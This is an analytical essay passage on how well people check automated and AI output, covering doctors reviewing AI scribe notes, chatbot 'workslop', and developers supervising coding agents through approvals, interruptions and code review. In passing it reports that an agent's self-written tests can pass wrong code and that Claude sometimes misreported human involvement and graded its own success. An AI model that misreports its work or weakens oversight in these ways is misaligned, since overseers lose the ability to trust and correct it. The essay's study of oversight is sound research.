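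Whether a person is a crumple zone depends on how much control she had. A reviewer is one if she must approve 100 reports an hour, can't see their sources and has no power to reject them. But some of the doctors in the study by Zhou and colleagues signed notes that still contained the transcriptionist's question marks, which took no special skill to notice. It seems fair to hold a doctor responsible for missing those, unless the hospital left no time to read the notes.

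In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green cites research showing that they mostly can't do this reliably. The oversight rule then gives a flawed algorithm unearned legitimacy, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge. It also lets the agency blame that person later. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review. The EU has since adopted its own oversight rule for high-risk AI.

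The evidence supports Green on reliability, but a poor checker can still be worth having. The doctors in Zhou's study removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. If an algorithm gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 25. That is a problem if the agency approved the algorithm on the assumption that she would catch 95% and leave two or three. The case for measuring what reviewers catch is therefore stronger than the case for removing them. People may also want a human being to appeal to, however many errors she misses.

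### Training, accountability and evidence

Training helps more when people see the machine fail than when someone only warns them that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant (*Misuse of automated decision aids*, 2008). Those who had experienced its failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

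In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This partly answers Elish, because it shows that responsibility can change how carefully people check. But those participants had the instruments in front of them and time to read them, and accountability can't do much for a reviewer who has neither the information nor the time to check it.

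Studies of showing evidence with each output have had mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had more success with designs that made people think first, such as asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People then followed wrong advice less often, but they liked these designs least. ECRI's advice on double-checking medicines rests on the same idea of thinking first. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations helped when they made an answer much easier to verify. A link to the exact line of an invoice would probably help more than a paragraph on why the total is plausible.

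### Planted errors and samples

If people search badly because errors are rare, an employer can plant extra errors for them to find. Many countries already require this in baggage screening, where software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. When 50 known targets were added to 250 ordinary trials, the students got better at finding the real targets and raised no more false alarms.

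A further experiment had students look for both Ts and Os, and the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. This is a serious limitation for office work, because planting misspelled names in a report might make a reviewer better at finding misspelled names but no better at noticing a missing row in a spreadsheet. Planted errors may also add little where two people already check everything. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they didn't improve cancer detection over having two people read each scan.

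Other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the effect, including delaying people's answers, filming them while they searched and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Having two people search reduced it in one study but not in another. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but those also increased false alarms.

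Another option is to stop reviewing everything and check a sample properly. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, ten of them wrong, and a careful reviewer has time for 300. On average she finds three of the errors and the other seven get through. If she glanced at all 1,000 and missed errors at Wolfe's rate of 30%, only three would get through. So sampling is worse at catching individual errors. What it does well is show that a problem exists. Each error has a 70% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

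$$1-0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If someone checking a sample finds an error caused by an outdated price list, correcting the list may also fix some of the errors she didn't see and prevent others in the next thousand outputs. Sampling therefore suits errors that share a cause and each do little harm. It is a bad way to check prescriptions, where a single error can kill someone.

The reviewer could read a sample chosen by an automatic check instead of a random one. If the check cleared 900 of the 1,000 outputs, including only two of the ten errors, she would have 100 left to read, eight of them wrong. When about one picture in ten contained a tool, Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 19% of the tools if they couldn't correct their answers. At that rate she would miss about 1.5 of the eight errors. With the two the check missed, the total would be 3.5, only slightly more than if she had glanced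 at all 1,000 outputs. She would also have ten times as long to read each output.

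## Chatbot drafts and the people who receive them, 2022 to 2026

A manager who opens a colleague's report often can't tell whether anyone has checked it, so unlike a baggage screener, she doesn't know whether her job is to look for errors. This has become more common since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and office workers began to use chatbots to write memos, summaries and emails.

Most earlier office software passed on its user's own errors. If a manager typed the wrong date into a letter or the wrong rows into a formula, she usually had the right information at hand to correct it. Speech recognition added errors, but many were obvious nonsense, like the patient "driving an Academy". A chatbot writes sentences that its user never thought of. When it gets a fact wrong, the sentence is usually still grammatical and sounds confident, which helps explain why lawyers have filed briefs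 citing cases that don't exist.

Polished drafts also remove a clue that helps readers spot careless work. Suppose a manager receives 100 reports, 20 of them careless. Spelling mistakes or messy formatting appear in 12 of the careless reports and eight of the careful ones. If she has time to check only 20 reports closely, she can pick the untidy ones and find 12 careless ones. If a chatbot has tidied all 100, she has to pick at random and will find about four.

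Readers have started to look for other clues. In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 76 people treated stock phrasing and formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text, and another 73 complained about unreviewed AI output. Stock phrasing is decent evidence that a chatbot wrote the text but weaker evidence that nobody checked it. A sender can also tell the chatbot to avoid such phrasing. Some recipients objected to getting a chatbot's answer at all, and one asked colleagues to "assume I've already asked the AI".

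### Engineers review what their colleagues build

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how chatbots changed work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed the office two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that they had started without a hypothesis. She attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and tools, and asked what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require their use.

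Employees worked faster, on a wider range of tasks and during more hours of the day, often without being asked. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* reports that product managers began writing code and researchers took on engineering work. Many found this empowering, and it reduced the company's need to hire people or bring in outside help. But the company's engineers then had to review and correct what their colleagues had made. Ranganathan and Ye write that, beyond formal code review, engineers also coached colleagues and completed their half-finished programming work.

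In the offices that Sassone studied in the 1980s, highly paid people took over tasks that their support staff used to do, whereas people at this company took on tasks that needed more specialised skills than they had, and specialists ended up checking their work. The informal checking is hidden labour, much like Appleberry's corrections to the college newspaper. An engineer who spends half an hour explaining to a product manager why the manager's code doesn't work has probably not recorded the time anywhere.

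People also had their own AI output to check. Some ran several AI agents at once, or wrote code by hand while a chatbot wrote another version. Ranganathan and Ye, quoted in Willison (2026), describe people who kept switching their attention, often stopped to check the AI's output, and had a growing number of unfinished tasks. Ye suspects that constant switching impairs judgement and increases errors. The cockpit experiments partly support this, because participants missed faults mainly when they had other tasks to do. However, nobody counted errors at the company.

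The study is good evidence that this kind of checking exists, but weak evidence of how much there is. It covers one company, where staff evidently liked the tools, and doesn't compare it with a similar company without AI. The researchers have described the study as work in progress. It also doesn't show that the engineers lost time overall. If a product manager's rough version saves an engineer five hours of programming and takes two hours to repair, the engineer gains three hours, though she may remember only the repairs. But if nobody would otherwise have built the product, she loses the two hours, and Ye says some of the new work was of this kind.

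Longer hours may be common among programmers elsewhere. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report by Multitudes, a company that sells tools for tracking engineers' work. The more than 500 developers in the report completed 27.2% more packages of code and submitted 19.6% more work outside their normal hours. The report doesn't prove that AI caused either change.

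### Two hours to repair a memo

In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University used the name "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance. Of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers they surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* estimates that each incident takes an average of about two hours to deal with, and that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. Fortune (2025) reports that some managers redid a subordinate's whole project or sent it back for heavy revision.

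According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, 40% of the workslop came from coworkers and 18% went from staff to their managers. Grudin thought people might put up with extra work from someone of higher rank. Here, much of the burden fell on peers and managers, who presumably tolerated it because they needed the work and had already received it.

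The survey has serious weaknesses. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform, and BetterUp's web page on workslop ends with a pitch for services meant to get better results from AI. The two-hour figure relies on people's memory, and a bad memo is easier to remember than a good one. Recipients also had to guess whether AI had written the work. Above all, there is no figure for how long the same people spent repairing bad memos before chatbots, which must have taken some time.

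Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* gives a monthly cost of $186 for each affected employee and estimates that 15.4% of all work received is workslop. If an hour of someone's time costs $50, $186 covers just under four hours, or about two incidents. Two incidents would be 15.4% of only about 13 pieces of work a month, and many office workers receive more than that in a day. Perhaps respondents counted every hollow email towards the percentage but only the worst cases as incidents.

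Even if the $9 million a year is right, it is a modest cost for a company with 10,000 employees. It comes to $75 a month each, or an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour. The company would recover this if AI saved the average employee about 21 minutes a week. So workslop could be a real nuisance to the people who receive it even if chatbots benefit their employer overall.

Surveys from 2026 partly support this. In April, Founder Reports asked 2,078 employed US adults whether they had ever had to fix or redo a coworker's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI. Forty-five percent said yes, but only 7% said it happened regularly. If 40% of workers receive workslop in a single month, one would expect more than 45% to have repaired some at least once. Recipients may ignore much of it, or the same people may receive it every month. This result comes from a press release, so it doesn't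 deserve much weight either.

The software company Workday surveyed more than 3,000 employees, half of them in leadership roles. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Workday concluded that nearly 40% of the value of AI is lost to rework and misalignment. Workday's *Stop Chasing AI Speed* expresses this as nearly four hours of fixing for every ten hours saved, which leaves a net saving of about six hours.

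According to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*, 77% of daily AI users said they reviewed AI work at least as carefully as human work. They may sincerely believe this, but they could still be wrong, like the radiologists who underestimated how many faulty reports they signed.

Checking may also help make the tools useful. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spent 26% of their AI time reworking the output, and that those that reworked the most tended to report larger savings. Businesses that use AI more probably do more rework and save more, so this doesn't prove that rework causes the savings. None of these surveys timed people at work.

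### Pay and hours in Denmark

Better data come from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, law, clerical work, programming and teaching.

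Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had used one on the job. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 93% had used one, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% said they put the saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure.

In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 18% of users had also taken on entirely new tasks because of them. Reviewing the quality of AI output and ensuring that AI use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related work. Multiplying the two figures suggests that roughly one user in 16 had a new checking task. The share who check AI output is surely higher, because someone who rereads a chatbot's draft of an email probably doesn't think of that as a new task.

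Some of the extra work went to people who got no benefit from the tools. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. These teachers are in the same position as a manager who receives an unchecked report, except that they can't save time by sending one back.

To see whether any of this affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard had to deal with the fact that chatbot users differ from other people. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore compared changes since November 2022:

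$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in users' pay}) - (\text{change in non-users' pay})$$

The estimated average effects on pay and recorded hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The effect on pay was also close to zero for people who used chatbots daily, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and people who had taken on new AI-related tasks. So people whose jobs now included checking AI output didn't earn measurably more for doing it.

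This counts against the idea that chatbots had made the working week much longer. But 2% of a 40-hour week is 48 minutes, and official records may not include time spent prompting a chatbot at lunch or in the evening, as people did at the company the Berkeley researchers studied. If checking replaced other tasks within the same hours, the records wouldn't show it. They also don't measure how much work people finished or how good it was. People could have spent the time they saved on producing more or on repairing colleagues' drafts, or they may have saved less than they thought. The data also end in December 2024 and concern chatbots, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

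### Errors that doctors leave in drafted replies

Studies in medicine have measured more directly how well people catch errors. When patients write to their doctors through online portals, some systems now use AI to draft a reply for the doctor to edit and send. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies, some with planted errors, to see whether the doctors would correct them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. Primary-care doctors welcome such tools as a way to save time, according to Medical Economics.

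If 20 drafts in 1,000 contained a dangerous error and doctors missed two thirds of them, about 13 would reach patients. A patient would struggle to catch these errors, since she wrote to the doctor because she didn't know the answer. Doctors did better in the study by Zhou and colleagues, removing about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, but they were checking notes they had dictated themselves and knew what the notes should say. The experiment with planted errors may understate how well doctors do with patients they know, or overstate it if real errors are rarer than the planted ones.

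Many clinicians barely use the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* follows 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases, but only about a quarter of the messages (227) kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. In one example, a patient with a stomach infection asked when to send in a sample. The draft suggested waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take three weeks. The clinician advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

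This kind of rewriting protects patients from the draft's errors but uses up most of the time the draft saves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they used and that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts may have made replies easier to start even when they didn't save time.

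### AI notes of the consultation

AI scribes have spread faster than drafted replies. A scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and writes the clinical note, which the doctor reviews and signs. Unlike the speech recognition that replaced typists, a scribe determines what the note includes and how it is worded.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors in 14 specialties used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no AI scribe. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while doctors without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. The gain from Nabla was therefore about 23 seconds. DAX made no clear difference. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so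 if the whole gain came from those visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each. Both groups with scribes also reported somewhat less burnout.

The trial measured time much better than errors. Doctors rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and their average answer was close to "occasionally". The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns. But doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so their answers can't show how many they missed and signed off on. A second randomised trial, summarised in Consultant360, found less exhaustion and less time spent on notes, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

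Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked for errors in the notes themselves. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived this check. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the surviving errors and agreed with all of them. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said she would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, but the scribe's note included a physical examination that described the rash.

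The doctor who took that call could immediately spot what was made up if she read the note, but a colleague who opened it a month later would have no reason to doubt it.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict review instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors that passed review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled contained an error. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which a hospital might supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%. All these rates count errors in drafts that doctors still have to check, so they don't show how many errors doctors miss.

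Doctors catch some of the errors in AI drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 AI drafts at a Melbourne hospital with the notes doctors finally filed. The doctors made 1,143 changes, three quarters of them additions. About 83% of the additions concerned something already in the transcript, so the doctors were mostly putting back what the scribe had left out. Panko's experiments suggest that omissions are especially hard to find, but these doctors had just seen the patient, which may have helped them notice what was missing.

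The same study estimates that the scribe cut documentation time from 17.4 hours to 10.3. Nobody timed the doctors; the estimate assumes that they read each draft once at an ordinary adult reading speed. That works out to about 2.5 minutes per note, compared with 4.2 minutes for typing one from scratch. *For the record*, a review of this technology, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate the Melbourne doctors would have saved no time. The comparison is rough because notes vary in length, but it shows how much the saving depends on how carefully doctors check. One of the study's authors was affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe.

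Hospital computer records are more reliable about time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, where those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors using scribes in an emergency department spent 73 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift and 9 seconds more after it. A little of the work seems to have moved into the doctors' own time, but far less than they saved.

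An unchecked AI note with errors may still be better than the note it replaces, but that depends a lot on how good a hospital's notes already are. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared AI notes that no clinician had reviewed with handwritten ones from 49 consultations at a South African hospital. The AI notes were better in 48 cases and tied in one, and the handwritten notes had at least five times the rate of clinically significant errors. But a larger comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, of 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers, found the AI notes worse on every measure of quality. Those note-takers were writing up five standardised cases, and probably had more time than doctors on a busy ward.

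Supporters of AI scribes often point out that a doctor reviews every note. In support, *For the record* reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those percentages match the results of Zhou and colleagues, but in that study transcriptionists made most of the improvement before the doctors saw the notes. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI scribe but no transcriptionist can't expect the same result.

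## Coding agents: approving actions and reviewing code, 2025 to 2026

A doctor with an AI scribe checks one note at a time, about a patient she has just seen, but a programmer may have to review changes that an AI agent made to a dozen files while she was away, including some files she has never opened. People use agents most for programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of about a million actions that customers' agents took with Anthropic's AI models, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

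Code should be among the easiest kinds of agent work to check, because people can run it and see whether it works before anyone depends on it. Anthropic expects checking to take more effort in law, medicine and finance. If programmers can't keep up with checking their agents' work, lawyers and accountants will probably find it even harder.

### One bug fix and five places to check it

Suppose an online shop's program refunds too much when a customer returns part of a discounted order. The shop's rule splits the discount across the items in proportion to their prices. A customer buys a $60 coat and a $40 scarf with $20 off the order, then returns the scarf. The scarf's share of the discount is $8, so she should get $32 back, but the program refunds her $40.

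A developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent reads the code, proposes a plan, edits several files, runs commands and writes tests. It then submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the new code to the shop's program. A colleague accepts ("merges") it, and the shop puts the new version online. But the agent has split the discount equally between the two items, so the refund now comes to $30.

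| Where a person can check | What she sees | Would she notice the wrong refund? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | A description of what the agent will do | Yes, if the plan mentions how to split the discount and she knows the rule |
| Each action | A command or file edit that needs her approval | Probably not, because she sees one small step at a time |
| The tests | Whether the new code gives the expected answers | Only if someone worked out the right answer independently |
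| The finished change | The lines the agent added and deleted | Yes, if she reads the formula and knows the rule |
| The running product | Refunds to real customers | Only if someone misses the $2 |

The mistake is easiest to fix in the plan, because there is no code to rewrite yet. The agent wrote the tests, so if it misread the rule, its test will use $30 as the right answer and the code will pass. Published tests can be unreliable too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming tasks for measuring AI models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

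Approving each action mainly protects against damage, such as a command that deletes customer records, and does little to catch a wrong formula. So a developer who stops approving actions but reads the finished change carefully has given up less checking than it might seem.

### Clicking "approve"

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company says that after many approvals, people stop paying close attention to what they're approving, a problem it calls approval fatigue. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

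The 93% figure doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests may deserve approval, as with drug alerts. Someone who never read the requests would presumably accept them all, so people are evidently reading some. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful requests people accept, and whether that share rises as people receive more requests.

Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a user has to approve every action and takes five seconds each time, 1,000 actions take 83 minutes. Reviewing only the eight irreversible ones, for a full minute each, takes eight minutes and would probably prevent more harm. But this works only if the software can reliably identify those eight, and a reversible action can still do damage if nobody notices it in time.

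Many users stop approving individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds), and more experienced users in around 9%.

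Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Figures from the company's own staff are consistent with that. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic sells the product.

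The same data could mean that people are checking less. A user who has turned off approvals can't refuse an action any more, so she has to interrupt if she wants to stop the agent. Interruptions would then rise even if she were no more watchful than before. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a turn with manual approval contains three requests, and users refuse 7% of requests. They then refuse at least one request in about 20% of those turns:

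$$1-0.93^3 \approx 0.20$$

New users approve manually in about 80% of sessions and experienced users in about 60%. If Anthropic's count of interruptions leaves out refusals, the number of stops per turn is

$$\text{new users: } 0.8\times0.20+0.05 = 0.21$$

$$\text{experienced users: } 0.6\times0.20+0.09 = 0.21$$

On these assumptions, experienced users stop the agent as often as beginners do, but more of their stops come after it has started to act. The rates match partly because of the number of requests assumed per turn. With one request, experienced users would stop the agent slightly more often than beginners, and with ten, slightly less often. In either case, the rise in interruptions is too small to show that supervision has improved.

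Many interruptions aren't corrections. About a third (32%) gave Claude missing technical information or corrected it, while 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

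Across customers' agents, harder work gets less human involvement. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The agent's questions make up for some of this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the instructions are obviously vague, but in the refund example the agent would first have to recognise that there is more than one way to split a discount.

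The most important measure is the share of the agent's mistakes that people catch, which can't be worked out from an interruption rate alone. Interrupting 9% of turns could be excellent supervision if Claude goes wrong in 10% of them, but it is poor if Claude goes wrong in 40%. Anthropic or a large employer could measure the share caught by planting errors, as airports do for baggage screeners, and comparing how many the same people catch in their 10th and 700th sessions. They could also record how soon each interruption follows the first wrong step, and count later bug fixes in auto-approved and manually approved work of similar difficulty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents among three things the public should be able to track, though it covers agents on the company's own systems, not its customers'.

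### What reaches the reviewer

Many software teams have a second programmer read each change before it becomes part of the product. This practice was still common when coding agents arrived, unlike card verification and newspaper proofreading. The changes, submitted as pull requests, are often short enough to read in one sitting. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a median length of 71 lines for 199,343 human-written pull requests for the code that sets up servers and networks.

 

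Agents' changes often have no recorded review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes made by agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They also compared agents with people in projects that had received changes from both.

| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, mixed projects | People's changes, mixed projects |
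| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| By at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Eighty-four percent of agents' changes had no human review on record. In the mixed projects, though, people reviewed agents' changes about as often as each other's. The overall review rate may be lower because many agents work in projects where one person both gives the instructions and accepts the result. That person may well have read the code without leaving a comment. The 84% also includes changes that projects rejected, so it doesn't show how much code they merged unread.

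The reviews themselves differed more. In the mixed projects, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's changes. Excluding these and other automated commands, people left about 43 comments per 100 changes by agents and about 74 per 100 changes by people. This suggests that people discuss agents' code less, although some of the comments are just "thanks", and a person may read the code carefully before giving an agent an instruction.

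There is less evidence on how long changes wait. In February, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) noted that little was known about how long projects take to merge agents' bug fixes. The number of review rounds gives some idea of the work involved. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If a team also completes 27% more changes, as the developers in the Multitudes report did, its reviewers have 42% more rounds to do (1.27 × 1.118). This figure is probably too high for most teams, because it assumes that AI wrote all the code and that both results apply to the same team.

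Merge rates are a poor guide to code quality. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of changes reviewed only by an automatic reviewer and 68% of those reviewed only by people, but people may choose to review the more promising changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also notes that a change may be merged because a reviewer fixed it, and that a project may reject good code for its own reasons.

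Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked whether merged code later needed fixing, comparing 6,774 changes by five coding agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. When an agent's change was fixed, the agent that made the change also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases, so people didn't have to write most of the repairs.

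However, someone or something had to notice the bug first. If a customer complains about a $30 refund and the developer passes the complaint to the agent, the customer has done the checking, even though the agent writes the fix. People might also be more willing to fix small bugs when an agent will do the work, which could explain part of the difference.

### Volunteers who limit AI contributions

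Anyone can offer changes to open-source software, and the maintainers who review them are often unpaid. Unpaid maintainers can't ask an employer for more staff when submissions increase, and the contributor may be a stranger who never comes back. An agent lets that stranger produce a plausible change in minutes, with a polished description and tests, but the change takes longer to review.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Most didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterward. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning and do the testing, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Some respondents said they would postpone such changes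 or send them to someone else. These are self-reports, so they don't show how often this happens.

Some projects have begun to write rules about AI-assisted contributions. A study that Rahman and colleagues cite found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, so at most about 26 of the 1,000 projects had a policy that didn't allow them. Human involvement was required by 74% of the policies, and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Projects that restrict AI use give reasons such as quality, accountability and uncertainty about where the code came from.

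Maintainers who require human involvement are trying to make the sender do the check. In the 60-minute example, a sender who skipped the check gained 18 minutes and left the recipient to deal with the errors. Requiring contributors to read their code before submitting it changes this only if maintainers can tell who has done so. They can't see whether a contributor read the code, but they can ask her why she split the discount equally. Such questions work better than a disclosure label, at least until contributors start passing them to the agent too.

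Stricter rules can also shut out people whom a project will need later. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turned them all away would lose little code, but long-serving maintainers were once newcomers. In another study, about 30% of contributors whose changes a project hadn't accepted said the experience had put them off. Newcomers already seem to be having a harder time. In 294 projects, the share of one-time contributors' changes that maintainers merged was 18% lower than researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Part of that drop may be welcome, if maintainers are rejecting more bad code.

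### METR's two experiments

The person who instructs the agent also spends time checking its work. The best-known experiment on how long programming takes with AI, run by the research organisation METR, is now out of date. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The 16 developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, according to Willison.

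Screen recordings from the trial suggest that the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often discarded output after checking it. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% is about 11 minutes. The task would still have taken 108 minutes without this work, so checking explains only part of the slowdown.

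METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

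Agents also made the time spent on tasks hard to measure. Some developers found it difficult to say how long each task had taken, because they would start an agent, work on something unrelated and come back later. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. A developer who finishes sooner but writes fewer tests may have left more checking to somebody else, and a comparison of completion times wouldn't show that.

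People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR doubts that the increases were this large, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, gave the lowest estimates. The early-2025 slowdown no longer describes current agents, but the developers misjudged their own speed then, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys like this one.

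### Who finds out which tasks failed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, estimates how often agents finish the company's researchers' work without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so improvements in the agents may account for only part of the increase.

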